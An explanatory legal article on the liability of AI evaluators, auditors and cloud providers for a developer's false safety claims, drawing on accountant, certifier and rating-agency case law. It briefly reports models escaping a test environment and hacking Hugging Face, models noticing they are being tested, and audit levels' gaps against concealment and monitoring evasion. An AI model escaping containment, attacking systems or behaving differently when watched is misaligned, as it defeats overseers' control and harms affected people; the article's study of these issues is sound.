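# Liability of auditors, evaluators and cloud providers for an AI developer's false safety claims

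## Who backs a developer's safety claims, and what makes a claim unlawful?

Companies that build advanced AI models publish claims about how dangerous the models are and what limits that danger. Outsiders often back those claims. Evaluators test the models, auditors review the companies, and cloud providers supply computing power and sell the models to their customers. If a claim is false and people get hurt or lose money, the developer is the obvious defendant. Whether anyone else has to pay is a separate legal question, which matters most when the developer cannot cover the loss.

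Courts have hardly begun to decide when auditors, evaluators and cloud providers are liable for an AI developer's false safety claims. Most of the relevant rules were developed for accountants, product certifiers, rating agencies and banks, so lawyers have to apply them to AI by analogy. The United States has the most cases of this kind, and English and European law differ from American law on some points.

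A *safety statement* is a claim a developer makes to the public or a regulator about a model's risks, its safeguards, or the developer's compliance with its own safety framework.

### The parties and who pays them

The developer trains the model and makes the safety statements. An *assurer* is an outside evaluator, auditor or certifier that tests or reports on those statements. It supplies expertise and, above all, credibility.

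Assurers support a developer's credibility in different ways. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report by an association of leading developers, lists three. Outsiders may confirm the developer's own tests by rerunning them or checking the reasoning, or they may attack the model with their own methods. They may also add specialist knowledge and extra hands during a busy testing period, which the Forum concedes has less to do with checking safety claims. A developer can therefore truthfully write that outside experts took part even if no outsider checked its conclusion.

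Developers also hold most of the cards in these arrangements. As *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) describes, they decide who gets access to a model and in what form, and researchers who probe models uninvited risk losing access or facing legal threats. Evaluators depend on the developer's goodwill for access and sometimes for money too, according to Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, the most detailed proposal so far for auditing the leading AI companies. (Several of its authors work at evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research, so they know the practice well and also have a stake in seeing it grow.)

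An *infrastructure provider* supplies the computing power or hosting that a developer uses to train or sell its models. The developer pays for this service, and if the provider also resells the models, its customers pay it too. Some infrastructure providers are also investors, who supply capital in exchange for a share of the developer. A cloud company can therefore profit as the developer's supplier, reseller and part-owner, and each role raises a different legal question.

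### Evaluation, audit and certification

People use these three words loosely, but the differences matter for liability because a court will ask what the assurer asserted and on what evidence.

Brundage and colleagues define an evaluation as any activity that measures or analyses the properties of an AI system or of the organisation that runs it. An evaluator asserts that specific tests on a specific version of the system gave specific scores. An audit is broader. The auditor systematically examines a company's records, technology and claims to give assurance that stated information is accurate or that the company meets a standard. A certifier asserts that a product or organisation meets a defined standard, usually in a form buyers can recognise at a glance, such as a product-testing laboratory's mark.

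Certification needs a standard to certify against, and frontier AI mostly lacks one. The Frontier Model Forum says the lack of technical standards makes results hard to compare. TechNet, a technology industry group, objected that Illinois's new audit requirement would force private firms to make highly subjective judgments without national standards, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*. The bill's House sponsor replied that boutique firms and the big accounting firms could already do the work. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim and Lai, 2026) borrows from business accounting to fill part of this gap, with a template for an assurance report and a grid for scoring a system against best practice. It is a prototype that has had early testing and is not yet an accepted standard.

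Audits themselves come in very different strengths. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs. The costs are their own loose estimates.

| Level | Time and access | Estimated cost | What can still escape the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months; the auditor sends queries to several model versions and sees some internal documents | $300,000 to $600,000 | Abilities that only skilled prompting brings out; gaps between paperwork and practice; any deliberate concealment |
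| AAL-2, moderate | Months; partial access to model internals, samples of logs, safety documents, interviews across departments | $1 million or more | Problems outside the sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to all models and the authority to examine any decision | Several million dollars a year | Compromised monitoring equipment; collusion among several parties |
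| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, unannounced inspections | Several million dollars a year | Wholly new evasion techniques; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

An AAL-1 auditor takes the company's word for most things. An AAL-2 auditor relies mainly on direct evidence but still assumes that the company is not lying. Only audits at the top two levels are meant to catch deliberate deception, and according to the paper, neither level was feasible as of January 2026.

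The paper concludes that frontier AI auditing, in this full sense, did not exist as of December 2025. Most evaluators could only query a model from outside. They worked under confidential, one-off contracts, and the next update could make their findings outdated. They tested models far more often than they examined how the company made decisions. Developers' published reports sometimes omitted the evaluation method or even the evaluator's name. The paper counts METR's review of a risk report by the developer Anthropic among the first audits to reach even AAL-1.

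The same paper warns that an auditor can be right about what it examined while readers draw a false conclusion about the company. The company may run riskier models than the one the auditor saw, or it may have changed a filter or added a tool since the test. Safe components may combine into an unsafe system, and the company may guard its public product well but its model files poorly. This matters legally because, in each case, the report is accurate but a developer who cites it as proof of general safety still misleads people.

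### An invented case

Developer D sells an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on computer systems by itself. D says an outside evaluator confirmed that the agent's safeguards stop it from tampering with hospital networks. That evaluator, E, had tested an earlier version for two weeks. Cloud company C hosts and resells the agent and repeats D's claim. The safeguards fail, and patients, business customers and investors lose $1 billion in total. D can pay $300 million, E can pay $10 million, and C can pay any sum.

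Whether E made a false statement depends on what it wrote, which these facts leave open. If E reported that in two weeks it found no way around the safeguards of the version it had, its report could be accurate, and the falsehood would be in D's paraphrase. If E wrote without qualification that the safeguards work, then E made a false statement of its own.

### Where safety statements appear

Developers make safety claims in several places, and a claim's audience largely decides which law applies. Safety frameworks, which last the longest, set out which dangerous capabilities a developer looks for and what it will do if it finds them. System cards are released with a particular model and summarise its test results. In risk reports, developers argue at greater length that the remaining danger is acceptable. A developer that sells shares to the public also describes its risks in a prospectus,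 and every developer makes looser claims in sales material, contracts and interviews.

Some of these documents used to be voluntary. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, a large developer must publish a framework and, with each new frontier model, a transparency report, which may be a system card. The report must summarise the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk and the extent to which third-party evaluators took part. The developer must also regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from its internal use of its models.

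### What makes a false statement unlawful for the developer

The oldest rule is the one against fraud. A person who sues for fraud must generally show a false statement of an important fact, *scienter* (intent to deceive or, in most US courts, severe recklessness), reliance on the statement, and a resulting loss. A fraud claim looks plausible if D knew that E had never seen the current version and hid that fact to win hospital contracts, but not if D's staff merely mixed up two version numbers.

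*Negligent misrepresentation* covers some of those careless cases. It means carelessly giving false information that harms someone who reasonably relies on it. Proving reliance is the main obstacle under both rules. A hospital that bought the agent because of D's claim can show reliance. A patient who had never heard of D usually cannot, and would have to sue on another basis, such as a product defect. Courts also tend to dismiss vague statements like "safety is our highest priority" as sales talk, whereas "an outside evaluator confirmed that the safeguards work" is specific enough to be false.

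Consumer protection law requires less proof. The Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer regulator, can act against a deceptive business practice without proving intent or showing that a particular buyer relied on the claim. It has already done so against companies that oversold AI products. States have similar laws, and in November 2026 California sued OpenAI under its own. According to the L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), the state alleges that the company "misled and endangered the public" after OpenAI models broke out of a test environment in July and hacked into the AI company Hugging Face. The case is important but so far offers little guidance on false safety claims, because the allegations are unproven and those the newspaper describes mostly concern how OpenAI tested its models rather than any particular sentence it published.

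Securities law protects only investors. The main federal anti-fraud rule, Rule 10b-5, forbids materially false or misleading statements in connection with the purchase or sale of securities, and it requires scienter. The law is much stricter about the registration statement for a public share offering, which includes the prospectus. The issuing company can owe damages for a material falsehood there even if it made an honest mistake. D would therefore face its greatest legal risk if it copied the sentence about E into a prospectus.

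Three states have added rules specific to AI safety statements. California's SB 53 bars a frontier developer, meaning one that trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, from making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or its management of that risk. A *large* frontier developer, with annual revenue above $500 million, also may not misstate its compliance with its own framework. The ban exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) and the New York State Legislature's *Transparency requirements* (2026), part of the state's RAISE Act, repeat the ban and the exemption almost word for word. California's law has been in force since January 1, 2026, and New York's ban begins on January 1, 2027. The National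 Law Review reports that Illinois's ban begins the same day as New York's, a year before Illinois's audit requirement.

D's sentence would break these laws only if it concerns "catastrophic risk", which the statutes define as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. One of those kinds is a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. An agent loose in hospital networks could easily injure more than 50 people, so D's claim probably qualifies regardless of the property damage. D would then plead that it spoke reasonably and in good faith. A recent and thorough test by E would help that defence a lot, but a two-week test of an older version would help much less, because D knew which version it had given E.

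The penalties are small compared with the harm. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, a thousandth of the loss in the example. Illinois and New York allow up to $3 million for repeat violations. Only the state attorney general can seek the California penalty. The penalty clauses in California and New York apply only to large developers, so a smaller frontier developer can break the ban without owing a penalty under them. Victims get no new right to sue. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* expressly rules one out but preserves their rights under other laws. It also allows a large developer to argue that somebody else is responsible for the harm, as D surely would.

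The three bans apply only to what a developer says about its own models, so none of them covers E's report or C's sales page. Even if C trains frontier models itself, the bans would cover what it says about those models, not what it says about D's. Anyone seeking money from E or C has to rely on the older law.

### Two distinctions that decide most cases

*Primary liability* is liability for one's own wrong, including one's own false statement. *Secondary liability* is liability for helping, inducing or controlling someone else's wrong. If E's report is false, E may face primary liability for it. If the report is accurate but E sees D misquote it and keeps supplying material for the sales campaign, a claimant would have to argue secondary liability, most likely for *aiding and abetting*, which means knowingly giving substantial assistance to another's wrong. C faces both kinds of claim because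 it repeated the statement in its own name and supplied the machines that D's business ran on. The secondary claim is usually harder to win because the claimant must prove D's wrong and, as a rule, that the helper knew about it.

The other distinction is between physical harm and *pure economic loss*, which is financial loss that does not follow from injury to a person or damage to property. American courts readily hold careless people responsible for foreseeable physical harm, even to strangers. They are far more reluctant when a stranger has lost only money, because one careless statement can cause financial losses of any size to any number of people. English courts make much the same distinction. French law has no such general rule and treats financial loss more like other kinds of loss.

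In the example, a patient whose treatment goes wrong has a physical injury. A hospital whose equipment breaks has property damage, and the income it loses as a result counts too. Whether corrupted data is damaged property is disputed, and a great deal of money could depend on the answer after an attack on a network. A business customer that loses sales because the agent goes offline has suffered pure economic loss, as have D's investors when their shares fall. The new state laws don't help the investors either, because California and New York both provide that a fall in the value of equity does not count as damage to property.

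## When can people who lost money relying on a safety report sue its author?

Suppose a chain of clinics bought D's AI agent after reading E's report and lost a month of bookings when the agent failed. The loss is purely financial, the clinics never had a contract with E, and D has run out of money. The clinics' best claim against E is negligent misrepresentation.

In most American states, the clinics would have to prove that E, in the course of its business or profession, gave false information for others to use in their business decisions. They would also have to prove that E was careless in obtaining or communicating the information, that they justifiably relied on it, and that this reliance caused their loss. Finally, they would have to prove that E owed a duty of care to them in particular, and many claims of this kind fail because the plaintiffs cannot prove this.

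The other requirements are also hard to meet when suing an AI evaluator. A report limited to what E found in two weeks may not be false, and carelessness is harder to prove against an evaluator than against an accountant. Investors sued the accounting firm Arthur Young over its audit of Osborne Computer, an early maker of portable computers. Their expert listed more than 40 deficiencies and concluded that the firm had not followed its profession's published auditing standards, Chief Justice Lucas wrote for the California Supreme Court in *Bily v. Arthur Young & Co* (1992). AI evaluators have no agreed standards, so the clinics' expert would have to persuade a court what a competent evaluator does in two weeks. Being a charity doesn't exempt a nonprofit evaluator from liability, since its staff test models for a living. Someone who posts test results as a hobby probably has a duty only to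 be honest with readers.

If the clinics win, they recover what they lost by relying on the report, such as the overpayment for the agent and the cost of the disruption. They don't recover the profits they would have made if the agent had been as good as E said.

### The American tests for who may sue

American courts have disagreed for almost a century about which readers a careless auditor must compensate. The leading cases are about accountants, and no court appears to have applied them to an AI evaluator.

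New York has the strictest rule, which began with a case about a rubber importer, Fred Stern & Co. In 1924 the accounting firm Touche, Niven certified that Stern was worth just over $1 million. Stern was insolvent, and an employee had entered $706,843 of invented sales in its ledger. The accountants supplied 32 numbered copies of the certified balance sheet. They knew Stern would show the copies to lenders, but weren't told which lenders. Ultramares, a finance company that had previously sold Stern only small amounts of goods, asked for a certified balance sheet, received one of the copies, and lent money it never got back.

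A jury awarded Ultramares about $187,000 for negligence. New York's highest court threw out that verdict in *Ultramares Corp. v. Touche* (1931), even though it agreed that a jury could find the audit careless. Chief Judge Cardozo feared "liability in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class", in which a single slip could ruin an accountant who didn't know how many people would read the certificate or how much they would risk on it. He contrasted an earlier case in which public weighers misstated the weight of a shipment of beans. The weighers had to compensate the buyer because they had given the buyer their certificate, knowing it would be used to work out the payment.

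The court turned this contrast into a test in *Credit Alliance Corp. v. Arthur Andersen & Co.* (1985). Someone who has no contract with an accountant can sue the accountant for negligence only if the accountant knew the report would serve a particular purpose, knew which party would rely on it for that purpose, and did something that linked the accountant to that party and showed that the accountant understood its reliance. Lawyers call this relationship *near-privity*, because privity is the relationship between the parties to a contract. The court applied the test to two lenders' cases, which it decided together. One lender's claim survived because it had met the accountants repeatedly to discuss the borrower's inventory. The other lender lost because it alleged only that the accountants knew or should have known that it was seeing their reports.

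Later decisions show how hard the link is to prove. In *Security Pacific Business Credit, Inc. v. Peat Marwick Main & Co.* (1992), the lender lost even though the accountants had helped their client negotiate a $20 million line of credit with several lenders, including the one that sued. The lender had also telephoned the accountants, but, as Lucas summarised the case, an unsolicited call from the lender is not enough. Judge Hancock, dissenting, complained that his colleagues had created one of the most forbidding barriers in the country to suing accountants. An evaluator in New York can therefore protect itself quite well by not talking to its client's customers.

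Most states take a middle course based on section 552 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law by a private body of judges, professors and practising lawyers. Under section 552, people can sue a careless supplier of information if they belong to a limited group that the supplier intended to guide, or knew its client intended to guide. They must also have relied on the information in the transaction it was meant to influence, or in a substantially similar one. The supplier need not have known their names or spoken to them.

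California adopted the section 552 rule in the Osborne case. Arthur Young had given a clean audit opinion on Osborne accounts that showed a small profit, but the investors' expert found a loss of more than $3 million. The partner in charge delivered 100 printed copies of the opinion. Osborne went bankrupt seven months later, and a jury awarded the investors about $4.3 million for professional negligence. The California Supreme Court held that an auditor owes a general duty of care only to its client. The investors could win on negligent misrepresentation only within the limits of section 552, and the jury had already rejected that claim.

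Lucas relied partly on the Restatement's explanation, which concerns whether the auditor knows the size of the risk. An auditor who learns that an investor is considering putting $10 million into the client knows roughly what a mistake could cost, so it can charge more or refuse the job. It couldn't do either if it knew nothing about the readers. The majority also thought it unfair to make the auditor pay for losses far out of proportion to its fault when the client had written the accounts. It expected experienced investors to protect themselves by contract or by making their own inquiries.

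New Jersey went furthest in the investors' favour. In *Rosenblum v. Adler* (1983), the owners of a retail business had sold it for shares in Giant Stores, whose audited accounts turned out to be fraudulent. The New Jersey Supreme Court let them sue the auditor for negligence. It saw no reason to treat accountants more leniently than other suppliers of products and services, and it expected liability to produce more careful audits, with insurance and higher fees covering the cost. The auditor owed a duty to all foreseeable readers who received the accounts from the company for a proper business purpose. Lucas objected that requiring readers to get the accounts from the company was arbitrary, because a person who gets them from a stockbroker is just as foreseeable and the auditor doesn't control who receives the company's copies.

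Only Wisconsin and Mississippi had joined New Jersey by 1992, and in 1995 New Jersey's own legislature largely reversed the decision for accountants. Its statute, which is roughly New York's rule, requires that the accountant knew a specifically identified person would rely on the work in a specified transaction and expressed that understanding directly to that person. The statute protects only accountants, so an AI evaluator in New Jersey would have to argue that courts should give it the same protection, and a claimant would reply that *Rosenblum* still applies to everyone the statute doesn't cover. Illinois, whose AI audit requirement begins in 2028, also has a statute that limits when accountants are liable to non-clients, and an AI auditor that isn't an accounting firm would have the same trouble using it.

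### The English rule

English law reached a position close to section 552 through different reasoning. In *Hedley Byrne v. Heller* (1963), an advertising agency had its bank ask a client's bank whether the client was creditworthy. The client's bank answered that the client was good for its ordinary business engagements. The client then failed, and the agency lost about £17,000. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held for the first time that a careless statement can create liability for purely financial loss without a contract, if the speaker has assumed responsibility to the person relying on it. The agency still lost its case, because the client's bank had stated that it answered "without responsibility".

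*Caparo v. Dickman* (1990) set the limits of auditors' liability. Caparo bought shares in Fidelity, an electronics company, and then took it over. Fidelity's audited accounts showed a profit of about £1.3 million, but Caparo alleged that the true figure was a loss of more than £400,000. The House of Lords held that the auditors owed Caparo no duty, because the law required the audit to help shareholders as a body supervise the directors, not to help anyone decide whether to buy shares. An adviser normally owes a duty only if it knows that its statement will reach the claimant, individually or as a member of an identifiable group, in connection with a particular transaction or kind of transaction. The adviser must also know that the claimant is likely to rely on the statement.

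Under *Caparo*, the purpose of an AI safety report matters a great deal. If E reviewed D's safeguards to help D's board or a regulator decide whether to release a model, an English court could well hold that E owed no duty of care to a customer who used the report to choose a supplier.

### How the tests apply to E and D's customers

Assume now that E carelessly produced a false report, and that several clinic chains read it before buying D's agent. Whether E owed them a duty depends on what E knew about them.

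| Test | D posts the report online for anyone to read | E knows D wants the report for a bid to five clinic chains | E also meets one of the five to discuss its findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-privity (New York) | No duty | Probably no duty, because E did nothing to link itself to the chains | Duty to the chain it met, probably not to the other four |
| Section 552 (most states) | Probably no duty | Duty to all five | Duty to all five |
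| Foreseeability (*Rosenblum*) | Duty to customers who got the report from D and used it to decide whether to buy | Duty to all five | Duty to all five |
| English rule | Probably no duty | Duty to all five if E knew they were likely to rely on it | Strongest for the chain it met |

The online report is the most common situation and the hardest for customers. They could argue under section 552 that E knew D sold agents to health businesses, and that those businesses are a limited group. But the group would be large, with contracts of widely varying sizes, and E could not have estimated in advance what a mistake might cost.

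Compulsory reports may be different because Section 552 has a separate rule for people under a public duty to supply information. They owe care to everyone the duty is meant to protect, in the kinds of transaction it covers. Customers could argue that an audit required by statute falls under this rule. The auditor would answer that the statute puts the duty on the developer, and that it is meant to prevent catastrophes, not to help clinics choose software.

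### When the assurer did not believe its own report

These limits protect assurers who make honest mistakes. An assurer that knows its report is false, or has no genuine belief in it, commits fraud, and far more people can sue. The California rule in *Bily* extends liability for intentional fraud to reasonably foreseeable third parties, who would probably include customers who read the report on D's website.

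An assurer can lack genuine belief in its report without deliberately lying. Cardozo sent the fraud claim in *Ultramares* back for a new trial because the accountants had certified, as a fact they knew themselves, that the balance sheet matched Stern's books, and a jury could find that nobody had checked. The accountants answered that they had followed normal practice by checking a sample of about 200 invoices. Cardozo accepted sampling for ordinary entries, but a $706,843 entry appeared in the ledger with no support in the journal, and the accountants did not claim to have examined any of the seventeen invoices behind it. He added that an expert's opinion can be fraudulent if its grounds are so flimsy that the expert cannot really have believed it.

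An AI evaluator could make both mistakes. If E writes that it tested the version D sells, but never checked which version was answering its queries, it has claimed knowledge it did not have. Evaluators have to sample because nobody can try every prompt, but sampling is a poor excuse once the sample contains a warning, such as transcripts in which the model remarks that it is probably being tested. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that such awareness may be more common than the company believes, so an experienced evaluator would struggle to claim it did not know about the problem.

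Fraud is still hard to prove. In *Credit Alliance*, the losing lender also alleged that the accountants knew or recklessly ignored the truth, and Jasen dismissed the claim because it gave no supporting detail. In the Osborne case, a senior auditor had found $1.3 million of unrecorded liabilities and recommended a letter to the company's board about its weak accounting controls. His superiors did not send one, and Arthur Young issued a clean opinion a month later. The jury nevertheless cleared the firm of fraud. An email from one of E's testers about a suspicious result would help the clinics a great deal, but it might not be enough to prove fraud.

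### Opinions, disclaimers and reports nobody read

E will probably argue that its report was only an opinion. Credit-rating agencies have tested this defence most thoroughly, because a rating, like a finding that a model's risk is low, is a professional judgment about an uncertain future.

Credit rating agencies have often defeated such suits in the United States. In *Ohio Police & Fire Pension Fund v. Standard & Poor's* (2012), a federal appeals court dismissed claims by pension funds that had lost money on highly rated mortgage securities. The court treated the ratings as predictive opinions and found the funds' relationship with the agencies too remote for a negligence claim.

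In *CalPERS v. Moody's* (2014), by contrast, a California appeals court let a negligent misrepresentation claim against credit rating agencies continue. CalPERS, the state's public pension fund, had invested $1.3 billion in three complex investment vehicles that had top ratings and then collapsed. The court would not treat the ratings as mere opinion, because the agencies had presented themselves as experts and had information about the vehicles that investors could not see. The vehicles were also open only to a restricted class of wealthy or institutional buyers, which helped CalPERS satisfy *Bily*. The court decided only that the claim was strong enough to proceed, and the agencies later settled.

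The Australian case, *ABN AMRO v. Bathurst* (2014), went to a full trial. Local councils had bought notes that Standard & Poor's rated AAA, and they lost more than 90 per cent of their money. The agency had taken a crucial figure for market volatility from ABN AMRO, the bank that created the notes, without checking it properly. The Full Federal Court upheld findings of negligence and misleading conduct. The AAA rating was an opinion, but it also implied that the agency had reasonable grounds for that opinion and had reached it with reasonable care. The agency did not know the councils' names, but it knew that buyers would rely on its rating and could not easily check it.

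The reasoning in the Australian case fits AI evaluation uncomfortably well. An evaluator that accepts the developer's own test results and turns them into a favourable conclusion has done roughly what the rating agency did. The fit is weaker on duty. The agencies rated particular products for people who were deciding whether to buy those products, whereas an AI safety report usually concerns a model that millions of people use for different purposes. (Opinions in securities filings have their own rules, which a later section covers.)

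Stating a narrow scope is usually a better defence than calling the report an "opinion". If E states that it tested one version for two weeks and saw no source code, a reader can't justifiably treat the report as proof that every later version is safe. The defence fails if E's description of the scope is false, or if E leaves out something that makes its limited statement misleading, such as a bypass its staff found while testing something else.

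Disclaimers are less predictable. *Hedley Byrne* shows that a clear one can defeat the claim. But since 1977 English legislation has required a business's disclaimer of negligence to be reasonable, and in *Smith v. Eric S. Bush* (1989) the House of Lords refused to let a surveyor rely on one against the buyer of a modest house. An English court would be less likely to protect a company that has its own lawyers and is buying AI agents. American courts often treat a clear warning as evidence that reliance was unjustified, although it rarely helps an assurer that lied. The Australian court gave little weight to the rating agency's standard warnings because investors were using the rating for the purpose the agency expected. So if E sells D a report to use in marketing, it can't safely count on a disclaimer that tells readers not to rely on the report.

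Some customers will never have read the report. The California Supreme Court held in *Mirkin v. Wasserman* (1993) that investors who had neither read nor heard a false statement could not sue in tort on the ground that it had affected the market price. A clinic that bought the agent because a rival had one would also lose, because it did not rely on the report. In some states, a customer who heard the substance of the report from D may be able to sue E, provided E expected D to pass it on.

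### What a reader of METR's review could rely on

An evaluator's exact words matter, as a real review shows. In October 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July, catastrophic risk was low from misaligned models, meaning models that pursue aims their developer did not intend. The three reviewers work at METR, a nonprofit evaluator. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models' abilities were still limited. But they called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that a higher risk would have come to light.

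METR was equally open about how it had worked. It used only Anthropic's internal version of the report and described its own review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but made no redactions. METR changed some wording in response to Anthropic's comments but none of its conclusions.

A business customer could reasonably believe that the reviewers had read the internal report, that they honestly held the view they gave, and that Anthropic had not cut anything from their text. The customer could also rely on their warning that examples missing from the public report made Anthropic's monitoring look weaker than the public evidence suggested. But it could not reasonably conclude that METR had tested the models itself, that later models were safe, or that an AI agent would work reliably in a clinic. The review was about catastrophe, and a product failure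 can cost a customer a lot of money without being catastrophic. If the reviewers' best guess turned out to be wrong, a customer would struggle to show that METR had made a false statement, since the reviewers had said how weak the evidence was.

Deeper access makes this caution harder to maintain. Anthropic shared extensive non-public data with METR for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks at the company for a related report on the pace of its research, and Anthropic redacted the most important evidence from that report, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Readers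 who can't see the evidence have to trust the evaluator's judgment, and *CalPERS* suggests that inside information makes such trust more reasonable. Deeper access should improve safety reports, but it also strengthens the argument that readers who lost money were entitled to rely on them.

It also matters who controls publication. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that, under terms announced in October, Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can demand narrow redactions, which METR may publicly dispute. Evaluators on the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers still need approval to publish, so a customer who sees one favourable report from such an evaluator has no good reason to assume there are no unfavourable ones.

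### What E wrote and what D said about it

If E's report was accurate but D's paraphrase of it was false, a clinic that read only D's sales page can't sue E for negligent misrepresentation just because the page named E.

But if E helped to write D's sentence or approved it, E would probably be responsible for it as its own statement, and would know that D meant customers to read it. Many evaluators would sensibly want a contract that forbids the developer from quoting them without permission. Such a clause lets E stop a misleading quotation, but it also creates a record of what E approved. If D sends over the draft sales page and E replies "looks fine", the careful limits in E's report may not protect it much.

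If E never approved the sentence but discovers it later, E should ask D to correct it. If D refuses, E should publish a correction where its contract allows. Silence alone usually won't cause D's statement to be attributed to E, but E could be sued for aiding and abetting if it continues to help with the sales campaign.

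## When is a certifier liable for physical injury?

A patient who is hurt when D's agent disrupts a hospital network has probably never read E's report. Not having read it would usually defeat a claim for lost money, but it matters much less in a claim for physical injury, where American courts are more willing to protect strangers.

One reason is that a faulty appliance can only hurt the people near it, so Cardozo's worry about an unlimited number of claimants carries less weight. A patient under anaesthetic also can't make inquiries or demand a guarantee, as an investor can. (The point about numbers is weaker for AI. One agent may run in thousands of hospitals, so E could argue that Cardozo's worry applies to physical harm too.)

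In *Leining v. Foster Poultry Farms* (2021), a California shopper claimed that chicken had been falsely certified as humanely raised. According to the law firm Severson & Werson, she couldn't use the rule for endorsers of products that cause physical harm, because the chicken hadn't hurt her. She could use only the narrower rule for financial loss.

### Two rules for physical harm

The *Restatement (Second) of Torts* has two sections that matter here. No court appears to have applied either of them to an AI evaluator.

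Under Section 311, someone who carelessly gives false information is liable for the physical harm that results when the recipient reasonably acts on it. The victim can be the recipient or anyone else whom the speaker should have expected the action to endanger. So if a hospital connects D's agent to its network because of a false report from E, an injured patient can sue without having read the report.

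Section 324A is about careless work. It applies to anyone who undertakes, for payment or for free, a service for someone else that they should recognise as necessary to protect other people. If they do the work carelessly and somebody suffers physical harm as a result, they are liable if at least one of these conditions is met:

- (a) their carelessness increased the risk of the harm;
- (b) they had taken on a duty that their client owed to the victim; or
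- (c) the harm happened because the client or the victim relied on their work.

These rules can lead to different results for the same report. Suppose E truthfully writes that it found no way around D's safeguards in two weeks, but its staff ran the attack software with the wrong settings and never noticed. Section 311 may not help the patients, because nothing in the report is literally false, but under section 324A they can criticise the testing itself. Careful wording therefore protects E less against injured people than against customers who lost money, although a court would hold E only to the work it had agreed to do.

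### The fire extinguisher, the shoes and the pressure cooker

In January 1963 Allen Hempstead, who worked at an apartment complex in Virginia, was helping put out a fire when a co-worker's extinguisher exploded and injured him. Its label bore the name of Underwriters' Laboratories (UL), a nonprofit testing company, and the words "Tested 500 pounds". UL had not made or sold the extinguisher and had no contract with anyone at the complex. It asked for judgment without a trial, but the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware refused in *Hempstead v. General Fire Extinguisher Corporation* (1967).

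Judge Steel could find no earlier decision on whether a testing company owes a duty to the people its tests are supposed to protect. He predicted that Virginia's courts would follow section 324A. UL argued that it did not approve designs and only listed products that met its standards. Steel called this argument "straining at words". The county's fire code let officials rely on a UL listing when they chose extinguishers for apartment buildings, so the listing had helped the manufacturer make the sale.

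Steel thought condition (a) was obviously met, because Hempstead would have been in less danger if UL had been careful. On that reading, almost any careless inspection increases the risk. A federal appeals court took a stricter view in *Patentas v. United States* (1982), which concerned the Coast Guard's inspection of a tanker that later exploded. Under its test, the inspector's carelessness must leave people in greater danger than they were in before the inspection, and an inspector who merely overlooks a danger doesn't do that. But a certifier is easier to blame than the Coast Guard if its label is the reason the product got into the building.

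The decision in *Hempstead* only allowed the case to go to trial. UL still had a serious argument that the design was sound and that the manufacturer had brazed the metal badly. If so, UL's approval of the design did not cause the explosion.

In the other leading case, *Hanberry v. Hearst Corp* (1969), the California Court of Appeal let a woman sue the publisher of *Good Housekeeping* for negligent misrepresentation after she slipped on her vinyl kitchen floor in new shoes. The magazine had let the seller put its seal on the shoes, and it assured readers that the products it advertised were "good ones". She alleged that Hearst had tested the shoes carelessly or not at all. Citing section 311, the court reasoned that Hearst owed buyers ordinary care in awarding the seal because it had lent its reputation to the product for its own profit.

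An AI evaluator would be tempted to use two of Hearst's defences. Hearst argued that "good ones" was only an opinion, but the court rejected this because Hearst had presented itself as an independent party with special knowledge. Hearst also relied on the seal's offer of a replacement or refund, but the court would not let that offer limit what Hearst owed for an injury.

The court refused, however, to hold Hearst liable unless it had been careless, as it might have held a manufacturer, because Hearst had at most examined samples and could not be held responsible for one badly made pair. (The EU's new Product Liability Directive, covered later, likewise applies to manufacturers and suppliers rather than certifiers.) Merely carrying an advertisement is also not enough to make a publisher liable as an endorser. In *Walters v. Seventeen Magazine* (1987), the California Court of Appeal dismissed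 a claim against a magazine that had advertised a product without endorsing it.

American courts still apply section 324A to certifiers. In 2021 the lid of a pressure cooker blew off in New Hampshire and severely burned Chayna Drapeau and her eight-year-old son. They sued the testing company Intertek, among others. Intertek argued that the family had relied on the wrong safety standard because another one covered electric cooking appliances in general. The U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire, in *Chayna Drapeau, et al. v. Bluestem Brands, Inc., et al* (2025), ruled that the choice of standard was a question of fact and let the negligence claim continue. It dismissed the family's consumer-protection claim because they had not connected Intertek to any of the allegedly false statements that came with the cooker.

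### Ships and aircraft

Shipping has relied on private certifiers for longer than almost any other industry. Classification societies inspect ships and certify that they meet the societies' rules, and a ship without a certificate has great difficulty getting insurance or cargo. Yet people who suffer losses when a certified ship sinks have often recovered nothing from the society that certified it.

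The tanker *Prestige* broke up off Spain in November 2002 and spilled tens of thousands of tonnes of heavy fuel oil. Spain sued the ship's certifier, the American Bureau of Shipping (ABS), in New York for more than $1 billion. The trial judge ruled that a classification society such as ABS owed a coastal state no duty, not even a duty to avoid recklessness. In *Reino de España v. American Bureau of Shipping* (2012), the federal appeals court left that question open but still ruled against Spain. It held that Spain's evidence, which included a former captain's warnings about the state of the ship, could not persuade a reasonable jury that ABS had recklessly disregarded a known danger and thereby caused the wreck.

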